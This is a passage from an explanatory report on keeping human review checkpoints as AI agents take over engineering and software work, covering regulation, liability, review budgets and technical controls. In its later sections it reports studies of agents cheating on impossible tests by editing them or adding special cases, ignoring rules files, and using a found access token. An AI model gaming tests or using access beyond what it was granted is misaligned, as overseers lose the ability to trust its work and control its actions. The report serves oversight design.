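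British Columbia's advisory is much stricter. It says that on projects involving safety or environmental risks, engineers should not rely on AI output unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind it. Taken literally, this would rule out most language models, since even their developers can't fully explain how the models arrive at an answer.

The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work*, which PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, approved in May 2026, is more realistic because it accepts that engineers may be unable to verify how a language model works internally. It expects more independent review of the output instead. It also describes the evidence that a complaints committee would consider. An engineer who used a commercial AI assistant should be able to show that they looked into the supplier, that the tool suited the task, and that a person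 checked the results. Engineers can't use the software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

There seems to be no public case yet of an engineering board disciplining someone for relying on AI. The nearest case is from patent law, where the US patent office publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney in August 2026 over a document filed in a lawsuit. The document contained AI-invented citations to the patent's own record (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*). The attorney had used a second AI tool to review the first one's work, but the false citations still reached the court (Kline, 2026, *In re Mitchell*).

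Engineering boards can also discipline engineers without showing that a design was faulty. In the US Virgin Islands, a board suspended licences after an engineer allowed his seal to appear on land surveys. He testified that he had not taken part in the surveying or visited the properties, according to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*. The case did not involve AI, but an engineer who seals an agent's design without reading it could face a similar complaint even if the design is sound.

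### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Compensation is a matter for civil law, separate from discipline affecting an engineer's licence. An engineering firm's client would typically claim that the engineer was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable engineer would have been. For work done with agents, there is little settled practice to compare against. NCSEA, a US federation of structural engineers' associations, compares an AI error to a mistake by an intern or junior engineer, and expects lawsuits over unsafe designs. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people, including insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. Every group held that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver. The participants were hand-picked, so the interviews don't measure opinion across the profession, but they suggest how insurers and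 lawyers are likely to approach a claim.

Most software developers have no licence and don't seal their work. Many engineers in manufacturing don't need a licence either, because most US states exempt people who work on their employer's own products. If one of them approves an agent's faulty work and someone gets hurt, the employer usually pays the damages, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence. The employee who approved the work is more likely to lose their job than to be sued.

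The company may then try to recover the money from the agent's supplier. This is often difficult, because standard software contracts cap the supplier's liability and make the customer responsible for checking the output.

Someone injured by a product can usually sue its manufacturer directly. In the EU, they must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A pump manufacturer therefore can't escape liability by showing that an agent designed the pump, or that an engineer reviewed it. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and a claim about a bad design often depends on whether a safer design was reasonably available.

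A new EU product liability directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software and AI systems. In principle, an injured person could sue the supplier of a defective agent. But if the agent only helped to design the pump, the person would have to trace the injury back through the manufacturer's decisions and tests, and no court has yet considered such a claim. The directive covers only harm to individuals, so a company whose coding agent deleted its live database would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

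### Does the EU's human oversight rule cover engineering agents?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. A related provision requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

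None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the listed uses include some in critical infrastructure, and the 2028 date covers AI that serves as a safety component.

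Whether Article 14 covers an engineering agent depends on what the agent is for. The table gives a likely reading of the Act, but courts and regulators have not yet tested that reading.

| AI system | Does Article 14 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Safety control in a public water or electricity supply | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety component of a lift that needs outside certification | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
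| Safety function in a car or aircraft | Not directly; these have their own EU rules | Depends on those rules |
| Agent that designs a bridge or a pump | Probably not | – |
| Agent that writes ordinary software | Probably not | – |

Article 14 is therefore unlikely to guarantee human review of agents' engineering work. An agent that designs a safety valve would probably fall outside the rule, while an AI system that operates the valve in a water network could fall within it. The Act mostly regulates AI at the point where it affects people, and leaves design errors to product and building rules.

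### The moral crumple zone

Making one person answerable can be unfair if that person had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where attention centred more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

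Cheong and colleagues ask whether approving a large pull request from an agent is meaningful control, as the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define it. Under that definition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and someone involved must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. A developer who skims the request may accept the responsibility but lack the understanding. An engineer with ten minutes to approve an agent's 80-page analysis could easily end up in the same position.

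Other people think that making a named person responsible is useful because it is uncomfortable for that person. An engineer who could lose their licence has a strong reason to read the whole analysis or refuse to sign. If no particular person is responsible, everyone can assume that somebody else has checked.

Some evidence suggests that blame does fall disproportionately on operators. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes of cars that a human and a computer drove together. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. The participants were members of the public judging short stories, so a licensing board might judge differently.

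The best-known real case supports both sides. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone. It also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the known tendency to stop paying attention. The driver took nearly all of the legal blame for a failure that was partly Uber's, but being clearly and personally responsible for watching the road had not been enough to keep the driver watching it.

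Experiments suggest that accountability can reduce automation bias under some conditions. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students perform a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Accountability for other things, such as responding quickly, did not have this effect. An engineering manager who asks reviewers to explain their judgement, but rewards them for speed, may therefore get little benefit.

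The effect was weaker among professionals. In a 1998 simulator study with airline pilots, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be held accountable made no clear difference, although pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more. The reminder may have added little because professionals feel responsible anyway. The developer survey described earlier is also discouraging, since developers whose systems could injure people reported less careful review than the others.

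None of these studies tested engineers sealing agents' designs. The evidence does suggest that responsibility can make a reviewer more attentive, but it can't show the reviewer something that never reached them. In the earlier illustration of a partly skipped review, 40 of every 100 serious errors never reached the reviewer, and the review stopped only 17. Suppose that personal responsibility raises the share noticed from 30 percent to 45:

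0.60 × 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.26

The review now stops 26 errors, which is an improvement. But 40 of the 74 that still get through were never shown to the reviewer, who therefore had no chance to catch more than half of the errors they might be blamed for.

Responsible charge is meant to prevent this by forbidding engineers to sign for decisions they did not control. It also gives them a reason to refuse, one that a client or manager has to take seriously. The engineer in the utility case told the agency that sealing the drawings would be inappropriate, and the ethics board agreed. A software developer who has to approve 30 of an agent's pull requests by the end of the day usually has no equivalent rule to cite.

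## Which decisions should still stop for a person?

A developer who has to approve 30 of an agent's pull requests by the end of the day might catch more errors by reading five of them properly. But then someone has to choose the five and decide what happens to the other 25.

### Why not stop everywhere, or only at the end?

Requiring approval for every action gives a person the most chances to stop an error, but it also uses up the attention they need to notice one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that people can't approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

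*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that when an agent can take only limited, reversible actions, auditing a sample of them catches more errors than approving every one at high volume. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but Anthropic's tester study gives a rough idea of how large the sample would need to be. The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. An auditor who noticed 60 percent of the dangerous commands they looked at would have to examine about 23 percent of all commands to match them (0.136 / 0.60 ≈ 0.23). A smaller random sample would catch less than even those inattentive testers did, so a team should choose most of its stops deliberately.

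Reviewing only the finished work, by contrast, can catch mistakes too late. An agent designing a pipe support might assume the wrong temperature range in the first minute and base 60 pages of analysis on it. The reviewer has to find that assumption in them, and the team then has to redo most of the pages. If the agent has also ordered the steel, the review can't prevent the purchase. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a person after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

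An agent can keep working while it waits for a person's decision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends pausing only the steps that depend on that decision. While an engineer considers the loads on a footbridge, an agent could collect data on available steel sections, but it should not start sizing the beams.

### Five criteria

Whether a decision should stop for a person depends first on the consequence of an error, which has little to do with the size of the change. An agent that reformats 3,000 lines of code may do no harm, while one wrong digit in a relief valve's set pressure could burst a vessel.

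Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because an error that someone can undo is only an expense. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, divides actions into those with no external effect, those software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. In engineering, a decision can move between these classes as the project advances. Changing a beam size takes seconds in a draft, costs money once the fabricator has cut the steel, and may be impractical once the building is up. The decision should stop for a person before the step that makes it harder to undo.

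An agent should stop for a person when it meets a new kind of case, because a good record on familiar cases is little evidence that it will handle unfamiliar ones well. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, an agent that has processed thousands of refunds under $100 should ask a person before its first four-figure refund. Similarly, an agent that has sized hundreds of water pipes should stop before sizing its first hydrogen pipe.

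An agent should also stop when it is unclear what people want. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends this even when nothing dangerous is about to happen, since a quick question can prevent a lot of work in the wrong direction. Krentsel and colleagues suggest searching for cases in which two plausible readings of the requirements lead to different results, and asking about them. This works only for ambiguities the agent detects. In the earlier pressure alarm example, an agent that took "10 bar" to mean gauge pressure might never have considered the other reading, so engineers should also list beforehand the questions they want to settle themselves.

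The last criterion is whether a machine can check the answer. Ghanem requires the check to be independent of the model doing the work and prefers conventional programs and mathematical proofs to a second AI model. Such a check can replace a human checkpoint only for the property it covers.

Ghanem adds two criteria to consequence, reversibility and machine checking: how much time there is to decide, and whether an attacker could influence the agent's inputs. An agent may act without supervision if the harm would be small, software can undo the action quickly, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence over the inputs. A person should approve the action if the possible harm is serious or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review. If there isn't time, the agent may act only within limits that a person set earlier. Some decisions always stay with people, including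 changing the requirements, changing the agent's own limits and switching off a safety control.

### Six examples

The table applies the five criteria to one decision from each of six disciplines. The recommendations are judgements about typical cases, and a project's details could change them.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Can someone undo it? | New or unclear? | Can a machine check it? | Stop for a person? |
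|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: choose the loads for a footbridge | The bridge could fail | Easily, until construction | Depends on the site and its users | Not for missing loads | Yes, before the analysis |
| Mechanical: refine the mesh of a stress model | The stresses are inaccurate | Easily | Usually routine | Mostly, by testing convergence | No, but show the test in the final review |
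| Process: replace a relief valve with a different model | A vessel could burst | Easily, until the plant restarts | Often new | Partly; it may miss an operating condition | Yes, before installation |
| Chips: waive a timing violation | The chip may not work | Only with new masks, after tape-out | Each waiver has its own reason | It finds the violation but can't always tell whether it matters | Yes, before tape-out |
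| Aerospace: convert a supplier's loads to metric | The stresses are wrong, with no error message | Easily, until someone relies on them | New when the file format changes | Yes, if the source states its units | When the format changes; otherwise sample |
| Software: delete "old" tables from a live database | The company loses data | Only with a working backup | "Old" is ambiguous | It can find recent use but not future need | Yes, before deletion |

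If consequence were the only criterion, nearly every row would have a stop. A mesh error can be as dangerous as a missing load, but a convergence test would reveal most mesh errors, while no calculation shows that someone left out the weight of a crowd on the bridge. The database decision depends on circumstances more than the others do. If the team has recently tested its backup, it could reasonably let the agent archive the tables and ask a person only before deleting them permanently.

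### What engineering bodies recommend

In July 2026, Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, published a simpler scheme with three risk tiers in its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*. Low-risk uses, such as formatting text or summarizing non-critical information, need a basic review for accuracy. For medium-risk uses, such as drafting technical summaries or supporting preliminary analysis, a competent engineer should review the output and compare it with known data, calculations or standards. High-risk uses, which influence design decisions, safety-critical parts, regulatory compliance or formal sign-off, need formal verification, an independent review, and records that trace the result to its sources and assumptions.

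The tiers work better for an assistant that does one task than for an agent that does many. In a single run, an agent might summarize data sheets, do a preliminary analysis and choose a pump. These steps fall into three tiers, and the choice of pump depends on the summary. If the agent misread a data sheet, a basic review of the summary may not be enough. A firm using agents should therefore rate each step by the most serious decision that depends on it.

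*Calculation models*, from the UK-based Institution of Structural Engineers, tells engineers to ask a language model about one aspect of a calculation at a time, such as the formula for a beam's resistance to bending, with a reference to the design standard. They should not ask it how to design the whole beam at once. The model should explain the process, and a person should work through the numbers.

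Part of the reason for this advice is out of date. The Institution considered language models unable to calculate reliably, and illustrated this with a ChatGPT answer from June 2025. The best models now do far harder calculations, and an agent can leave the arithmetic to ordinary engineering software. But working step by step also lets the engineer see each choice before the next one builds on it. This restores the pauses for informal checking that an agent's uninterrupted run removes.

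The drawback is the number of stops. A building with 40 types of beam and four checks on each would need 160 stops, which would take more than 13 hours at five minutes each. The engineer would probably start skimming well before the end. It would be more practical to approve the method for each check once, let a conventional program apply those methods to all 40 types, and then review the inputs and any beam that is unusual or close to its limit.

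The Institution also ties its advice on checking to the UK categories for highway structures. For the simpler categories, 0 and 1, a competent licensed engineer must check the work, and the Institution strongly discourages using an AI model as the checker. For categories 2 and 3, the designer must record which model they used, and the checker should not use that model or any tool built on it. This extends the existing rule on separate analytical models to AI. Firms may find it harder to follow than they expect, because products with different names can run on the same model.

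*Implementing AI in structural engineering*, separate guidance for organizations from the Institution of Structural Engineers, suggests using a checklist or risk matrix and having a senior engineer review any design that AI produces. It also suggests keeping AI tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown they understand the process themselves.

### Risk tiers for code at Meta

Both engineering bodies want a person to look at everything, however briefly, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, lets some code changes into its products without any human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system called RADAR decides which changes can skip it.

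RADAR uses a machine learning model to score each change by how likely it is to cause an incident in the live product. By default, only the safest 5 percent of changes written by people can qualify for automated review. The limit is the safest 50 percent for AI-written changes from sources with a good record. These sources do narrow jobs, such as removing unused code, and must have gone 60 days without causing an incident, with few of their changes undone or rejected. RADAR excludes open-source code and code subject to financial reporting law. An AI reviewer then reads each remaining change and sends it to a person if it detects any sign of risk. Approved changes from AI sources also wait for a set time, during which a person can reject them.

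RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers later undid the changes it had reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the rate of incidents was one-fiftieth. Most of this difference could come from choosing safe changes in the first place. In one example that Adams and colleagues give, the riskiest 10 percent of changes by score include 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent would then have a much lower incident rate even if everyone reviewed both groups in the same way:

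(0.40 / 0.90) / (0.60 / 0.10) ≈ 0.07

The results therefore show that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble, but not that automated review is better than human review of the same changes. In the example, 40 percent of the incidents come from changes outside the riskiest tenth, which is one reason to review much more than that tenth.

| Scheme | What determines the level of review | Lightest treatment | Strictest treatment |
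|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers Europe | What the engineer uses AI for | Basic human review | Formal verification and independent review |
| Institution of Structural Engineers | Category of structure | Check by a competent licensed engineer | Independent check that avoids the designer's AI model |
| Meta | Risk score, source, type of code and AI review | No human review | Ordinary human review |

Meta's scheme suits a company that can release a change gradually and withdraw it quickly. A bridge designer can't do either, so the third row of the table is a poor model for structural work. But bridge designers can also check only a limited amount, and working out that limit helps.

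### A review budget

Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 239 software practitioners, treat reviewers' attention as a limited resource that a project has to allocate. Consider a team whose agents and developers produce 200 changes a week, with 40 hours available for review. If a careful review takes 45 minutes, the team can do

40 / 0.75 ≈ 53 reviews

It could instead give all 200 changes 12 minutes each, but then none would get a careful review. Suppose that 12 of the changes have high consequences and 24 have medium ones. The team could divide its time like this:

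| Tier | Changes | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, two reviewers each | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Medium, one reviewer each | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Low, random sample | 164 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Total | 200 | 53 | 39.75 |

No person reviews the other 159 changes, so the team must rely on automated checks and on being able to undo changes. Writing this down forces someone to decide which work will go unreviewed. Otherwise, that depends on who is busy that week.

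If the number of changes doubles and the mix stays the same, reviewing the 24 high-consequence changes takes 36 hours. That leaves four hours, enough for five reviews, for the 48 medium-consequence changes and 328 low-consequence ones. Keeping the original standard, including a sample of ten low-consequence changes, would take 106 reviews and 79.5 hours. If the team does not plan for this, its reviewers will probably try to fit all 106 reviews into 40 hours, leaving under 23 minutes for each.

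The team could find more reviewers, limit how many changes its agents submit, or improve its automated checks so that some medium changes can safely move to the low tier. Using one reviewer for the high tier would not be enough, because the high and medium tiers would still take 54 hours.

Growth on this scale is realistic. At Meta, changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year, and the changes people submitted roughly doubled in length. Longer changes take longer to read, so a team in this position could not assume 45 minutes would still be enough.

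### What if someone puts a change in the wrong tier?

Tiers require someone to judge the risk before anyone has reviewed the work, and that judgement can be wrong, as Boeing's was with MCAS. Many developers already make such judgements informally. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 36 percent said they assess a pull request's risk to decide how much attention to give it.

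The budget above shows how much depends on these judgements. Suppose the original 200 changes contain ten serious errors. Suppose also that a careful reviewer notices 60 percent of the errors in a change, two independent reviewers together notice 84 percent, and someone with only 12 minutes notices 20 percent.

| Where the ten errors are | Errors found with tiers | Errors found with 12 minutes for every change |
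|---|---|---|
| Six in high, three in medium, one in low | 6.9 | 2 |
| Spread evenly over all 200 changes | 1.4 | 2 |

If the tiers identify most of the dangerous changes, they more than triple the number of errors found. If they are no more accurate than chance, the team would do better to skim everything. A team should therefore test whether its tiers work.

One safeguard is to put a change in the higher tier whenever its risk is unclear. *R-BED* similarly distinguishes high-consequence systems with verified controls and current evidence from those whose evidence is stale or unresolved. But using the higher tier takes more time. The team in the example would need 12 more hours if it moved 16 uncertain changes from low to medium. It would also help if someone other than the author chose the tier, since authors benefit from a light review.

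The other safeguard is the random sample of the low tier. It catches very few errors directly, because it covers only 3 percent of those changes, but it can show whether the tier contains changes that belong higher up. Over 13 weeks, the team would review 65 low-tier changes. If 2 percent of the tier were in the wrong place, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be

1 − 0.98⁶⁵ ≈ 0.73

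A quarter without any such finding would be only modest reassurance. Even if reviewers recognized every misplaced change they saw, 65 clean results would rule out only rates above about 4.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence, and that could still mean seven misplaced changes a week. A team whose worst errors are dangerous needs a larger sample, or a rule that keeps anything dangerous out of the lower tier.

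### DUCTILE: adapting the procedure, not the judgement

Tiers sort separate changes, but an engineer also has to decide where to stop within a single analysis. In DUCTILE, the approach behind the GKN Aerospace trial described earlier, the agent reads the company's written procedure and adapts it to the new data, verified engineering software does the calculations, and the engineer reviews the plan and makes the final judgement.

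With this separation, a language model never has to calculate a stress itself. But the agent wrote a new script, outside the verified software, to process the loads. A mistake in that script could have given the verified tools the wrong numbers, so the engineer needs to review the script or test its output.

Stopping at the plan was particularly efficient. The plan listed all four changes in the new data, with a proposed way to handle each, so the engineer could judge these choices before any calculation depended on them. Developers also seem more willing to reject a plan than a permission prompt.

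Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tested the agent on a longer version of the task, in which it also had to set up and run the structural model. Besides the ten correct runs mentioned earlier, they tried a version in which they told the agent to stop and alert the engineer if the data did not match the procedure. It did so in all ten runs, before using the loads tool, and listed the four discrepancies. The same agent with the same data could therefore either adapt or stop, depending on its instructions. Someone at the company has to decide which differences an agent may handle alone. A new file format seems a good candidate, while a new correction factor for the forces probably deserves a question. (Making sure that an agent obeys a stop is a separate problem.)

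The results come from only ten runs of one task with a fairly simple sequence of steps. Before the final test, the researchers fixed several problems, including errors that smaller models made and a larger one avoided, and conflicting settings in two company documents for the computer that runs the simulations. They expect contradictory documents to make the agent less reliable, but they did not test this. They used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and DUCTILE calls for repeating the tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or procedures change.

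Even the researchers found it hard to keep checking the AI agents' work. When a second agent had approved the first one's work, they felt more tempted to accept it, and they read the conclusion before examining how the agent had reached it.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues distinguish dexterity, such as knowing a tool's commands and file formats, from judgement, such as knowing whether a result makes physical sense. They expect agents to take over the dexterity and want engineers to keep the judgement. But they warn that this could leave engineers with a "hollow supervision role". They see this emerging in software engineering, where people lose the satisfaction of solving small problems and do more intense, tiring work. An engineer who spends all day approving decisions made by other people and agents may be too worn out to judge them well, even if the checkpoints are in the right places.

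## What keeps a checkpoint from being bypassed or worn down?

Even a well-placed checkpoint fails if the agent can get around it or the reviewer has stopped looking closely. Technical controls mainly prevent bypassing, while organizational ones mainly keep reviewers able and willing to look closely. Researchers have tested some technical controls on coding agents, but most organizational measures are based on argument or on experience from before agents existed.

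### Why written rules are not enough

Many software teams write their rules for agents in a text file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of a session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, took instructions from such files in public projects and used small programs to check whether agents' later changes followed them. Agents always followed 54.4 percent of the 2,053 instructions and never followed 37.3 percent. They followed instructions about the development process, the kind closest to a checkpoint, only 34 percent of the time on average. These figures are rough because the typical instruction had only three changes to check it against, and about three in ten of the checking programs the researchers inspected did not measure the instruction correctly.

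Rules that tell an agent to leave a step to a person seem to work even less well. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave agents real tasks from open-source projects, some of which had such a rule. In the 37 runs on those projects, no agent left the step to a person on its own. Across all the projects, agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When told which rule they had broken, agents ran missing checks nearly every time but handed over the step in only 3 of the 37 runs.

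That is a small sample, and the models are several months old. Agents also don't always follow the rules they are given. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), the best model complied with 63.8 percent of a project's policies, and with 71.2 percent when the researchers supplied the policies directly.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a filter that blocked forbidden requests from agents to a mock online service. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked them all. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Dhuri also meant to test a one-page rules file alone, but an error in the test script kept the filter on whenever agents had the file. The experiment therefore shows that the filter worked, but it leaves open how well the file would work without it.

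### Approval that the system enforces

A software team can set its repository to block any change that lacks the required approvals. The server checks for the approvals, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's memory. Mechanical and structural firms can do something similar with a design-data system, which stores drawings and models. The system marks a drawing as unreleased until the checker and approver have both accepted it, and purchasing staff order only from released drawings.

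This control guards only one route to the irreversible step. An agent that can log in to the live server can change it without merging anything, and one with email access could send an unreleased drawing to the fabricator. Someone has to list every other route and block it.

The approval also has to apply to the exact version that goes ahead, or an agent could add a change after the reviewer has finished. In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (2026), Holloran, a software developer, recommends checking permissions again when the action runs, since an approved action may sit in a queue while people change jobs. Holloran adds that the approver should have permission to carry out the action. Otherwise, a junior employee could approve an agent's refund that they could not issue themselves.

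Some controls stop working when part of the system breaks. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Jarmak describes building a queue to hold certain decisions for a person. An audit later found that some scripts skipped the queue when a component was missing, which engineers call failing open. Jarmak recommends testing for this in an isolated copy of the system by removing each component in turn, rejecting an action, letting a request time out and reusing an old approval. The action should not run in any of these cases.

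Requiring approval can ensure that someone clicks the button, but not that they read what they are approving. In a 2014 study of three open-source projects, Shane McIntosh and colleagues found that parts of the code with less review coverage and participation tended to have more defects after release. This is a correlation, and the study predates AI agents.

### Approval by someone else

An engineer who approves the work of their own agent is not providing an independent check. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked the Copilot agent for the work does not count, and another reviewer has to approve it.

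A newer feature can weaken this separation. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI reviewer's approval can count towards a pull request's required approvals. The feature is off by default, but if an administrator turns it on and the repository requires one approval, a developer's pull request could merge without a second person seeing it. Administrators can limit the AI's approval to certain files, so a team could still require human approval for payment code, for example.

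Requiring a second person to approve the work also does little if two busy colleagues routinely approve each other's agents' work. Requiring a reviewer from another team would help, though it takes more time. Nobody seems to have compared how many errors are caught in agents' work with and without this kind of rule.

### Separate identities and narrow permissions

The AWS outage described earlier shows why an agent should not simply inherit an engineer's access. With a separate account, administrators can give the agent only the access its task needs and can tell its actions from the engineer's in the log.

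The limits fail if the agent finds another set of credentials. In Dhuri's experiment, one agent found an access token in the project's files and used it in all five runs that lacked the rules file. The test system also mistakenly exposed four companies' access keys to every agent, and one agent printed all four. A researcher studying boundaries made this mistake, so a busy product team could too.

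Narrow permissions also cause delays when a legitimate task needs more access. Engineers under pressure may then grant broad access temporarily and forget to remove it, so temporary permissions should expire automatically.

### Tests and policy files that the agent may not change

An agent should not be able to edit the tests that judge its work, the build scripts, or the files that set its own permissions. A repository can require a named owner's approval for changes to these files. Cheong and colleagues suggest such an owner for tests and build scripts. The list of owners needs the same protection, or the agent could edit the list instead.

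*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how much restricting agents' access to tests reduces cheating. It gave agents programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written requirements, so they could pass only by cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which was the main way some models cheated. But other models wrote code that recognized the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, though agents then did worse on ordinary tasks.

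Letting the agent stop and ask for human help also reduced cheating in some models. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 percent to 9 percent on one set of tasks but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models may behave differently. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used similar tasks and left the tests editable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, always by adding a special case for the faulty test, and left no edited tests behind. Read-only tests would therefore have prevented none of this cheating. Someone who read the code, or ran a hidden test based on the requirements, could have found it.

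Telling the agent that a person would review its work cut the number of cheats from 22 to 6 on the same 60 tasks. Telling it not to write special cases for tests cut the number to 1. A written instruction can evidently work very well for a specific, foreseeable problem, but it still makes sense to enforce rules whose violation could do serious damage.

### Organization-wide settings

Users tend to loosen their agents' permissions over time, so some products let an administrator set limits for everyone. In Claude Code, for example, an administrator can turn off the mode that bypasses permission checks, and users can't turn it back on.

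Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies combine automatic checking with other limits. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands outright. Gusto, a business software company, routes agents' connections to other tools through a controlled system, and one of its engineers returns to checking each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. These are a vendor's accounts of satisfied customers, so they show that the arrangements are practical but not how much harm they prevent.

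Central settings don't help if an engineer uses an unapproved agent on a personal laptop. They also concentrate power in administrators. By default, a person must approve GitHub's automated workflows, which can test or release software, before they run on code from Copilot. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes this step. GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets, but a single administrator can still change the setting.

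### Isolation, staged release and rollback

An isolated workspace gives the agent a copy of the files and no connection to the live system. The agent can make mistakes there without damaging the live system, and a person decides what leaves the workspace. Isolation fails if the workspace has a forgotten network connection or contains live credentials. It also doesn't protect against a bad design that someone approves.

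In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users first. This limits the damage a fault can do, but rare faults take time to appear. Suppose a fault affects one session in 10,000. The team would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the product has 100,000 sessions a day and 1 percent of them use the new version, reaching that number takes about 30 days.

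Rollback restores the previous version, but it cannot recall an email or recover data that nobody backed up. A team should practise restoring from its backups, since an untested backup may not work. Physical engineering has rough equivalents in prototypes and commissioning tests, but a bridge cannot be restored to an earlier version.

### Make an inventory before introducing an agent

A team can protect a checkpoint only if it knows the checkpoint exists. Formal checkpoints are written in its procedures. To find the informal ones, the team could ask engineers to go through a recent job and say where they paused, whom they phoned and what nearly went wrong. It should do this before an agent takes over the work, while people still remember how they did it.

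The table shows part of an inventory for an imaginary firm that designs pipe supports.

| Checkpoint | Kind | Owner | What changes with an agent | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker signs the calculation | Formal | Checking engineer | More reports arrive each week | Limit on reports per day |
| Someone confirms the loads with the plant | Informal | Lead engineer | Agent reads the loads from a file | Agent cannot start the analysis until the lead engineer confirms them |
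| Analyst doubts an odd result | Informal | Analyst | Analyst sees only the final result | Analyst makes a hand estimate before opening the report |
| Analyst notices an old data sheet | Informal | Analyst | Agent may use the old sheet | Report shows each source's date and revision |

Each checkpoint needs a named owner who checks whether it still works and must approve any changes to it. The owner also needs the power to stop the work. Otherwise, the role becomes another moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

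The case for an inventory rests almost entirely on argument. The GKN researchers found that the written procedures omitted things engineers did, which suggests that a search would find some unwritten checkpoints. But nobody seems to have tested whether teams with an inventory lose fewer checkpoints, and no inventory will include every judgement an experienced engineer makes.

### Treat the removal of a checkpoint as a change

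The OSHA rule on management of change, described earlier, gives chemical plants a procedure for changes that seem minor but could be dangerous. That procedure can be adapted fairly directly to checkpoints.

| What OSHA's rule asks about a plant change | The same question about a checkpoint |
|---|---|
| What is the technical basis? | Why is this stop no longer needed, and what is the evidence? |
| How does it affect safety and health? | Which errors did the stop catch, and what will catch them now? |
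| Which operating procedures change? | Which documents, settings and training need updating? |
| How long will it last? | Is the removal permanent, or when does the stop return? |
| Who must authorize it? | Who can approve this without benefiting from faster work? |

The procedure should apply to changes to software settings as well as documents. A new rule that lets an agent run commands without approval, broader permissions for its account, or a supplier's new default can remove a checkpoint. A program could compare the current settings with the approved ones every day and alert the owner to any difference.

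OSHA exempts replacements in kind from its management-of-change requirements. A procedure for reviewing changes to checkpoints needs a similar exemption, or people will ignore it. A change could be exempt if the same decisions still reach an equally qualified and independent person, with the same information and enough time. Replacing one reviewer with another from the same group would usually qualify. Replacing a reviewer with an AI tool would not, even if the tool is better, because someone should first review the evidence for that.

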